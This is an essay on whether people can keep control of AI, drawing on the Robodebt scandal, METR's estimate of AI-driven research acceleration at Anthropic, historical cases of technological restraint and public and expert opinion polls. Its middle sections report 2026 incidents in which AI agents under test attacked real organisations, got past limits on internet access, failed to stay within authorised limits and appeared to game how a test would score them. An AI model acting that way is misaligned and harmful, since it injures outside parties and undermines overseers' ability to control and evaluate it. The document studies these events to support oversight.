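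In an invented example, a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half. Averaging over the year gives her an income of $500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she appears to owe money for the period when she most needed help. Australian law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, so the method was unlawful as well as unfair.

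For years, officials had compared the same records only to choose which cases to review. Each year compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases, asking the recipient and, if necessary, the employer for details. Robodebt was initially meant to cover 866,857 cases with as little staff work as possible, because the expected savings depended on that. The Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, found that officials deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online (overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). The letters asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, while the agency's website advised people to keep payslips for six months. In the 2015 trials, only about 40% of recipients made contact.

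According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the inquiry concluded that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". This can be consistent with the experiments in which human reviewers made a machine's results worse, because those reviewers often had little information that the machine lacked. The compliance officers who checked files before Robodebt, however, could ask employers for details the computer did not have.

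Many people could have stopped the scheme. In late 2014, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might conflict with the law. In February 2015, officials told two ministers that the plan would require a change in legislation. One of them, Scott Morrison, later prime minister, signed the document on 20 February and agreed that officials should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March the proposal stated that no legislation was required. It also falsely claimed that the way the government assessed income would not change. The Cabinet approved the proposal. The commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan had fundamentally changed.

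Four outside checks named by the commission also failed to hinder the scheme, including the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, and the tribunal that hears appeals against its decisions. One reason is that a senior official misled the Ombudsman in 2017, as a government watchdog later found. The watchdog did not refer the case to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence. Canberra Daily reports that it also found that Morrison was not corrupt, and that it blamed the departments for his failure to realise that their advice was misleading.

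The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, about five years after the lawyers' warning. According to The New Daily (2023), the government had by then wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, and in 2020 it agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement. It also cancelled every debt based on averaging, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised (APRA, 2024).

Robodebt's control loop failed mainly at the decision step. People inside the government had noticed the problem before the scheme began, and the government could have switched it off at any time. The goals of the loop's parts were also badly aligned, since the commission found that public servants had gone to great lengths to oblige ministers who wanted savings. The scheme did not create a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, because the averaging was simple arithmetic and several people had foreseen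 the trouble with it. Yet 381,000 people waited years for anyone to answer for it. Being able to understand a machine and switch it off is therefore not enough for control if the people with the power to stop it have reasons not to.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government give people a clear way to challenge automated decisions, publish the rules behind those decisions so that independent experts could check them, and consider setting up a body to audit such decisions. It also recommended that departments have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. These measures would help outsiders notice a bad scheme sooner, but would do less about insiders who already know it is bad. The commissioner wrote that preventing a repeat would depend on the will of the government of the day.

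### AI's share of AI research

Anthropic has reported two figures on how much of its own work Claude does. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September 2026, according to a stock market filing reported by The Straits Times. In a post that month on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

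The share of code that Claude writes is weak evidence of who controls the work, since a person can direct work without doing it, as an executive does when dictating a letter. The share of research that Claude leads is more relevant to who sets the goals, because whoever leads a piece of research chooses many of the smaller goals within it. Supervisors can keep control of the larger goals only if they understand the work well enough to reject it.

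METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives an outside estimate of the effect on progress. METR is a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Its researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data and staff. METR states in its *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic give it access to their models.

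METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, using an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate varies a good deal with the method.

| Measure | Speed-up | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main calculation | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR, using Anthropic's data |
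| METR's overall range, allowing for other doubts | 1.3 to 3 times | METR's judgment |
| Different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | METR, using Anthropic's data |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times | METR |
| Technical document for the Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times | Anthropic |
| Workers' own productivity with the best internal model | about 12 times | Anthropic staff, in informal polls |

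According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already made a similar complaint in its May review of an Anthropic risk report, finding that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and the way it framed its questions.

Even if reports of a twelvefold gain are accurate, the company as a whole may have sped up much less. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole job would take about 54% (1/2 + 1/24) of the time it took before, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The company could then gain most by speeding up the half that people still do at their old pace. That half may include the checks that keep people in control, so a company in a race would be tempted to hand those over to AI too.

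METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, rather than 1.9 times. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, most of the help came from AI assisting human researchers, who remained in control of the process. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

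The estimate may be too high, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. It could also be too low for future years if automating more of the research speeds it up further. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had no confidence in that conclusion.

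The public cannot settle these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap. He may well be right, if the causes are what METR was allowed to see. But outsiders still have to take the most important reasoning on trust from one organisation, METR, which had access because Anthropic granted it.

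The speed-up makes safety reviews go out of date sooner. If a review takes three months and the pace of progress doubles, the models will have advanced twice as far by the time anyone reads it. For example, Anthropic finished training two unreleased models between August and October, roughly while METR was conducting its assessment. People would have to review faster, or stop training during reviews, to keep as much control as they had the year before.

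### The incidents of 2026, by date

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. According to METR's investigation, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from reporting by Fortune and Axios in August.

| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
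|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The attack begins | 0 |
| 13 July | The attack ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | 9 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks | 38 |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood, another AI safety organisation, publish their findings | 46 |

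Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI's containment may have prevented further attacks, but it came a week too late to limit this one. The loop failed at noticing, since OpenAI could not decide how to respond to an attack it did not know its agents were making. The test was meant to measure the agents' abilities, but METR also concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how it would score them. The attack was therefore also a failure to align the agents' goals with OpenAI's.

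Anthropic's case took longer to reach the public. According to Anadolu Agency, the company disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during faulty evaluations. The evaluations went back to April. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

OpenAI reacted faster in the autumn. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and published an account by 25 September. Five days is much faster than 46, although a single agent is easier to investigate than 700. The Associated Press linked the company's response to incidents in the summer in which its agents had probed American government websites, but the public did not hear about those incidents until late September.

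### What the pauses stopped

After the July attack, OpenAI suspended for two weeks the training that prepared its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in its September 2026 post *Path to Astra*. The investigators had published their findings only two days before the delay ended, so people outside the company had almost no time to argue for a longer one.

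Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Other training continued, since Anthropic finished two unreleased models between August and October.

In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause. It said it would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved giving them tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI noticed this fault before the public had the model, when it could still stop the model just by not releasing it.

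These pauses are good evidence that AI companies can still interrupt their own work during a race, which some writers say is impossible. They are weaker evidence that anyone else has control. The companies themselves decided when to stop, how much to stop and when to start again, and Hugging Face, which had suffered the harm, had no formal say. The pauses also mostly stopped work on computers that the companies controlled, which is much easier than recalling agents that have already reached someone else's computers.

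## Technologies that societies steered, and ones they did not

The AI companies' pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks, so someone who believes that technology follows its own course could dismiss them as delays. The history of other technologies is a better test of that belief, because it covers decades.

### Autonomous technology

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the belief its best-known form in the 1950s. He used the word *technique* for all methods worked out rationally for efficiency, including office procedures and advertising as well as machines. He thought that once people know one method works better than the others, they no longer really choose between them. He concluded that technique had become autonomous and obeyed only its own laws, which left no room for human autonomy.

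The political theorist Langdon Winner examines this idea in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He distinguishes it from technological determinism, which in its strongest form is the view that a society's technology is the fundamental condition shaping everything else in it, and that changes in technology are the most important cause of social change. Critics reply that nobody can isolate one cause among so many, and that societies also shape their technology. But even if this strong form of determinism were true, people might still control their society by controlling its technology.

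Winner thinks that "technological drift" is often a better description. His example is the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. After a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the area for fishing trips, the herders adopted the machines because they made the yearly roundup faster. They then stopped staying with the animals through the winter, and the reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the roundups exhausted pregnant females. Many families could not afford to run snowmobiles and gave up herding, and a fairly equal society soon divided into rich and poor. The herders had each decided to use a snowmobile, but nobody had intended these wider changes. They might have been able to control the outcome, since they could have tried to agree on limits if they had seen what was coming.

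Believing that technology is out of control can also be a convenient excuse. Winner notes that Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, partly blamed runaway technology for the crimes of the Nazi regime. Fear of a technology can also speed up its development. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), by the historian G. Pascal Zachary, describes Albert Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. The letter helped to start the American bomb programme, which raced against a German effort that made little progress.

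### Lee's argument that people never had control

The computer scientist Edward A. Lee argues in *Are We Losing Control?* (2021) that people cannot lose control of technology because they never had it. He finds it absurd to think that 7.8 billion people could control anything together. He compares steering technology to driving on roads that change with every turn the driver takes.

Lee mainly argues that nobody really designs technology from the top down. After 40 years of writing software, he came to think that engineers mostly produce variations, which their tools and users then select. He cites the philosopher Alain's observation that Breton boatbuilders copied existing boats. Bad boats sank and nobody copied them, so Alain said that the sea itself shaped the boats. Lee suggests that teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did. He thinks that privacy laws have achieved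 little because they try to change only what companies do, and that outlawing particular technologies will not work either. He thinks people can at best nudge the process with incentives, penalties and education.

But people can control a selection process by changing what survives it. A harbour authority that refuses to let boats sail without lifeboats changes which boats get copied, even though it designs none of them. Lee himself says that gentle nudges can redirect a supertanker. Chin and colleagues would count that as control if the ship reliably went where people wanted. Lee may be right that nudges often fail to do this, but checking requires looking at particular technologies.

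### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why control so often comes late. As Croy (1996) summarises the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can change the technology. Early on they can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the smog or the effects of leaded petrol.

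Collingridge thought that better forecasting was hopeless, so he advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. Croy objects that such flexibility costs money. To decide how much to spend on it, people need some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said they could not have. Croy answers that foresight comes in degrees. The electric car was fairly new in 1990, for example, but people could predict its effects much better than anyone could have predicted those of the petrol car in 1908. When people know very little, he recommends pursuing several options and making sure that some of them are easy to correct.

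*Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that a new technology may do harm in a familiar way. Chemists will know what a factory's smoke does to people's lungs even if its machinery is entirely new. Late control is also possible, since rich countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and then made them much cleaner. The dilemma therefore makes control difficult but does not prove that it must fail.

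*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a similar problem mathematically. People can learn about a technology by developing it, which is risky if they cannot undo the results, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. The paper recommends a limit on the speed of development that regulators adjust as they learn, because going slowly now leaves them able to stop later. Yet it calls the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause in "giant AI experiments" premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught researchers a great deal. The paper appeared in June, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Even without that attack, a good outcome would not show that the risk had been worth taking.

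### Cases of restraint

**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974, a group of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared that the experiments might, for example, create bacteria that resisted antibiotics. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

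According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), everyone observed the moratorium. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) treats Asilomar as evidence of the value of industry initiative, but there was hardly an industry yet. Genentech, the field's first major company, was founded the year after the conference. Most of the scientists relied on public funding, so the funders could enforce the rules. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also raises the possibility that the scientists were lucky, because they knew too little to tell whether the experiments were safe.

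**Nuclear weapons.** In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, the five countries that had already tested such weapons could keep them for the time being, while the other members promised not to acquire any. In return, the five promised to negotiate disarmament and share civilian nuclear technology. International inspectors check that members do not divert nuclear material into weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa, however, dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991. The United States also helped limit the spread by protecting allies such as West Germany and Japan, which therefore had less need for bombs of their own.

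An earlier attempt, the American Baruch Plan of 1946, had failed. It proposed to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, but would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that some researchers draw a lesson for AI from this, that rivals will think a plan unfair if it locks in one country's lead. Yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty locked in the lead of five countries and nearly every other country signed it, so countries may accept an unequal agreement if they get enough in return.

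**CFCs.** Manufacturers began using these gases in refrigerators in the 1930s, and later in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, at first agreeing only to halve their use of the main CFCs. They later agreed to phase out these gases completely, and every UN member joined the treaty. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries switch to other chemicals. Countries have now eliminated about 99% of the substances the treaty covers.

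The agreement also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that the air contained more of one banned CFC than it should have. Others traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted. Global control worked here because the violation was detected and then corrected, which counts strongly against Lee's claim that outlawing particular technologies will not work. It also shows that billions of people can control something together through their governments.

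**Blinding lasers.** In October 1995, governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The agreement has no inspections and allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily. Even so, no army is known to have used the banned weapons on a large scale, perhaps because armies have many other ways to disable enemy soldiers.

**Gene-edited babies.** In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited in the hope of making the children resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and some called for a worldwide moratorium. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. These responses came too late to prevent the births but probably deterred imitators. Nobody else had announced such a birth by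 2025, although American start-ups had begun to raise money for research on editing embryos.

### Cases where control failed or came late

**Fossil fuels.** People knew early that fossil fuels were dangerous, so Collingridge's dilemma is a poor explanation for the failure to control them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that scientists have understood the basic mechanism of global warming for over a century, and that they confirmed its potential severity two or three decades before governments took it up. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992, yet in 2024 the world emitted over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in 1990. Companies and countries that profited from the fuels resisted controls, and nearly everyone else depended on the fuels.

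Nuclear power was available as a substitute for coal, but many countries restricted it instead. Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest example of his dilemma. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and scientists project that the radiation will cause about 4,000 early deaths from cancer. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Societies can therefore succeed in controlling a technology but choose badly which one to control.

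**Social media.** In the 1990s, American politicians expected the web to do so much good that, as Zachary recounts, they largely freed its companies from taxes and from liability for what appeared on their sites. Social networks grew up under those rules. By the time politicians were seriously worried about their effects on elections and teenagers, billions of people used them. Governments have begun to act. Australia, for example, barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main platforms in December 2025. But these efforts have come late, and researchers still disagree about how much harm the networks do.

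**The flash crash.** On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, at its lowest point. Most of the fall happened within minutes. American regulators found that an investment firm had used a program to sell $4.1 billion of contracts tied to share prices. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the trading in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This increased trading volume, so the first program sold even faster. An automatic five-second pause in the Chicago market where the contracts traded was enough for buyers to return.

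American exchanges already had rules for halting the whole market, but the fall had not been large enough to trigger them. In June 2010 the exchanges began to pause trading in individual shares that moved by 10% within five minutes. In 2013 they lowered the threshold for halting the whole market from 10% to 7%. The new rules caused some trouble in August 2015, when nearly 1,300 pauses in one day made some funds hard to price. But this is much the kind of correction Collingridge wanted, since the exchanges noticed the mistake at once and could fix it easily.

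### What the successes had in common

The entries in this table are rough judgments. "Value" includes military as well as commercial value.

| Technology | Number of actors | Ease of checking | Value when people tried to control it | Substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Few laboratories | Fairly easy | Low, though promising | Safer versions of the experiments | Brief pause, then rules |
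| Nuclear weapons | Dozens of capable states | Moderate | Very high | Protection by allies | Slow spread |
| CFCs | Few producers, many users | Fairly easy | Moderate | Good | Nearly eliminated |
| Blinding lasers | Few armies | Hard | Low | Other weapons | Hardly used |
| Gene-edited babies | Many laboratories | Hard | Low | Embryo screening | Very rare |
| Fossil fuels | Nearly everyone | Fairly easy | Very high | Poor until recently | Emissions still rising in 2024 |
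| Social media | Few companies, billions of users | Hard | Very high | Poor, because people go where their friends are | Late and partial control |
| High-speed trading | Few exchanges, many traders | Easy for exchanges | High | Same trading with pauses | Better control after the crash |

The value of a technology and the availability of substitutes seem to matter most. Restraint succeeded without inspections where people had little to gain from the technology, as with blinding lasers, and it failed with fossil fuels even though emissions are fairly easy to estimate. Having few actors did not help much with social media, because those few made a great deal of money from it. Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging case for controlling a valuable technology, though nine countries have them. But eight cases are too few to separate the effects of the four factors, and different cases might lead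 to a different conclusion.

The cases refute the claim that people can never stop a technology. A determinist could still argue that people can stop only technologies they do not much want. That fits most of the cases in the table, but it is a far weaker claim, and it makes the outcome depend on what people want.

### Technologies that history forgot

Histories of technology are mostly about what people built. When a government or a laboratory drops an idea, it may leave only a few documents that nobody reads. Suppose, for illustration, that people considered 100 dangerous technologies and held back from 40 of them. If historians know about all 60 that went ahead but only 10 of the 40 that did not, people will appear to have held back in 10 of 70 cases, or about 14%, when the true figure is 40%.

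Other errors make restraint look more common than it is. In 1964 the United States cancelled Project Pluto, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that would have spread radioactive material as it flew. The government may have given up very little, because ballistic missiles could do the job better. Russia has since tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile, so even a real decision to stop may not last. Some apparent successes are failures kept secret. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then built a huge programme to make them, which the rest of the world learned about mainly from defectors years later.

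The missing cases are therefore a good reason to distrust claims that restraint almost never works. But they do not show how often it works with technologies as valuable as AI, because people seldom forget inventions that could be very profitable.

### How advanced AI compares

AI looks most controllable when judged by how few actors are developing it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that most development of the most capable systems takes place in the United States, so one government could impose a short pause. A lasting halt would need the cooperation of other countries, above all China. Having few actors helps only if they want to stop. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes a "catastrophic mismatch" between those who have the power to govern AI and those who have an interest in doing so. The few companies are also competing with one another, as in the race model, where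 precautions slow a team down.

Checking compliance would be harder than with CFCs. Inspectors could find the huge data centres that train the largest models, which is why some people propose limits on computing power. But the same chips can run a weather forecast or train a dangerous model, and anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) adds that enforcement may get harder as better software makes training cheaper. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists AI among technologies that are hard to define, so a ban may cover harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

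AI's commercial value is the strongest reason for pessimism. *Explosive growth from AI automation* considers it possible that AI will multiply economic output many times over, and notes that there are few historical examples of regulating anything comparable. The closest may be the machinery of the Industrial Revolution. Britain tried to stop it from spreading abroad by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate until 1824 and restricting exports of machines until 1843. Samuel Slater left for America anyway in 1789, having memorized the design of the latest cotton-spinning machines, and soon helped to build a mill there. The paper concludes that regulation might delay AI's economic effects, but it finds no compelling reason to expect a delay of several decades.

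Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, is more hopeful in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She argues that people who fear a machine would destroy humanity should seriously consider the obvious option of not building it. Such a machine would be worthless to its builders because it would kill them too. The British, by contrast, were trying to keep others from getting something that clearly benefited whoever had it. But companies will hold back for Grace's reason only if they believe in the danger, and many of them expect to be able to control what they build.

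Analysts also disagree about whether narrow AI systems could substitute for general ones. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that a long moratorium could still allow narrow systems, such as those for biology and medicine, and could permit more as researchers came to understand AI better. Alfonseca and colleagues doubted that systems restricted enough for formal checking could help much with problems like epidemics. AlphaFold, a narrow system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has already been very useful to biologists. But it can't write software or answer customers' letters, and companies now pay large sums for general systems that do both.

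## Surveys of the public and of experts

The history of other technologies suggests that restraint depends largely on what people want, and some moral arguments about handover depend on whether people would agree to it. Surveys are useful evidence of what people want and would agree to. They are much weaker evidence of whether people can keep control, because people's belief that they could stop a machine does not make it easier to stop.

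### What Americans want

In October 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, published a poll on what the American government should do about AI. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said it of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents could call every goal important, so the ranking of the goals is more informative than the level of support for human control alone.

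People can want control over AI without expecting to have it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed about the poll, said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 adults in mid-September 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Respondents preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. The United States could do both only if China slowed down too, which would probably take an agreement that each country could check.

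In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked a question close to the hospital example. It told people that AI might read medical scans better than humans, and 81% still preferred a combination of human and AI to AI alone, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026). Most people would naturally assume that a doctor and a machine together make fewer mistakes than the machine alone, so this preference may not show that they would accept worse care to keep a person involved. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled suggest that the assumption is often false when the machine is better than the person. To find out what people would give up for human control, a pollster would have to tell them that the doctor's review might add errors.

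Elon University's May 2026 survey covered a slower loss of control. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 55% of adults were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically as AI spreads, while 15% were confident. Among chatbot users, 39% said they were growing too dependent on chatbots for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. The 22% figure could easily be too low, because people who are successfully manipulated may not notice.

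The University of Southern California published another survey on 2 November 2026. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) also reports that distrust of the big technology companies crosses party lines.

### How the wording moves the answer

Polls on whether AI might wipe out humanity have produced very different results. The figures below come from Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

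| Date | Sponsor and pollster | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, YouGov | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | about 75% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo News, YouGov | It is somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| October 2026 | ABC News, Washington Post, Ipsos | There is a high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% |

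The fall in the table probably comes from the wording of the questions, because Americans did not become calmer over these three years. Quinnipiac found that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in the year to March 2026. The wording matters because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can agree that AI "could" threaten humanity, deny that AI is likely to destroy humanity, and be unsure whether 5% is a high risk.

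Answers to questions about losing control depend just as much on what people are asked to imagine. In the Yahoo poll, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. In the ABC poll, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. The percentages are nearly the same, but the first question was about AI that nobody can stop, while the second was about something closer to gradual disempowerment.

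Offering a middle answer also changes the result. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys. In a recent one by the Pew Research Center, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. In the ABC poll, which apparently offered no middle answer, 57% thought AI bad for society and 42% thought it good. The positive share was more than four times as large in the ABC poll as in the Pew survey. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, so the direction of opinion is much more certain than the size of the gap.

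Sponsors could also influence the answers through the questions they choose. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute favours a cautious approach to AI, and its 2023 poll found that 72% wanted to slow development and 8% to speed it up. The Associated Press and NORC have no such position, and in 2026 they found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. On this question, at least, the institute's views don't seem to have distorted the result much.

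### Would a handover have consent?

None of these polls asked directly about a handover. Still, if eight in ten Americans want their government to keep AI under human control, a handover today would almost certainly lack their consent. Americans also have little trust in the companies involved. Only 5% of the people Quinnipiac asked thought the organisations developing AI represented their interests, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

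People can use AI heavily without consenting to be governed by it. In the Yahoo poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, but people who find chatbots helpful may still want to be able to switch them off.

Americans are also only a small share of the people whose consent would matter. Axios describes a 2023 KPMG study of 17 countries in which 71% of people thought AI regulation necessary. A separate survey found that 62% of British adults wanted laws on the use of AI. Confidence that governments could regulate it ranged from 45% in Britain and 49% in the United States to 70% in India and 86% in China. These figures are old, and wanting regulation is not quite the same as wanting human control, but they suggest that a worldwide arrangement that left control with governments would seem much safer to some populations than to others.

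Opinion may change, particularly if AI cures diseases that doctors could not. A later majority in favor of handing control to AI would deserve more weight than a poll taken now, because people would know more about what they would gain and lose. But it would deserve less weight if AI systems had persuaded them, and Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that such systems are good at persuading people.

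### What experts expected in 2023

In February 2023 the Pew Research Center and Elon University published a canvass that asked experts whether, by 2035, AI systems would be designed to let people easily control most of the decisions that technology helps them make. The respondents were not a random sample of any profession, so the reasons they gave are more informative than the number who gave each answer.

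Pew Research Center's *Themes from those who expect tech will not be designed to allow* (2023) groups the pessimists' reasons. Many thought that powerful companies and governments had little to gain by giving users more control. Others thought that people would keep giving up control for convenience, or that the systems were becoming too complicated for users to direct. Mark Crowley, a computer engineer at the University of Waterloo, thought that designers could give people a meaningful veto by 2035, but he was not confident that they, or whoever paid them, would choose to.

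Other respondents questioned what control would mean in practice. Pew Research Center reports that the futurist Jamais Cascio imagined people choosing freely from a list of options without realising how much an AI system had left off it. He thought the harm would be small if people could still do something not on the list. Marcus Foth, citing the state of the planet, welcomed the prospect that the humans now in charge would no longer make the decisions. But his complaint is about particular people, who could be replaced without handing their decisions to a machine.

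### AI researchers' estimates

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading AI journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the latest results, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the details. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, well before the incidents of summer 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580.

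The researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The question combines two outcomes, so someone who expects people to live comfortably under AI control may give the same number as someone who expects them all to die.

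The median doubled from 5% a year earlier to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points, from 16.2%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and when many answers are 5% or 10%, the median can jump from one to the other even if few people have changed their minds.

To test the effect of wording, the 2023 survey asked about outcomes like extinction in four ways, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The median answer was 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the fourth, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. That is inconsistent, because failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more probable than all of them together. Different researchers answered the two questions, so no individual need have been inconsistent, but naming a cause may have made the danger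 easier to picture. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

A worse problem with the forecasts of progress is that they depend on how the question is asked. In the latest survey, the researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when every *occupation* could be automated, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to defend, and AI Impacts does not fully understand it.

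These researchers also disagree with one another. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that the middle 90% of the answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%. It put the same question to 241 language models, nearly all of which gave loss of control as the most likely cause. The models' answers are hardly independent, since they were trained on human writing, including writing about these surveys.

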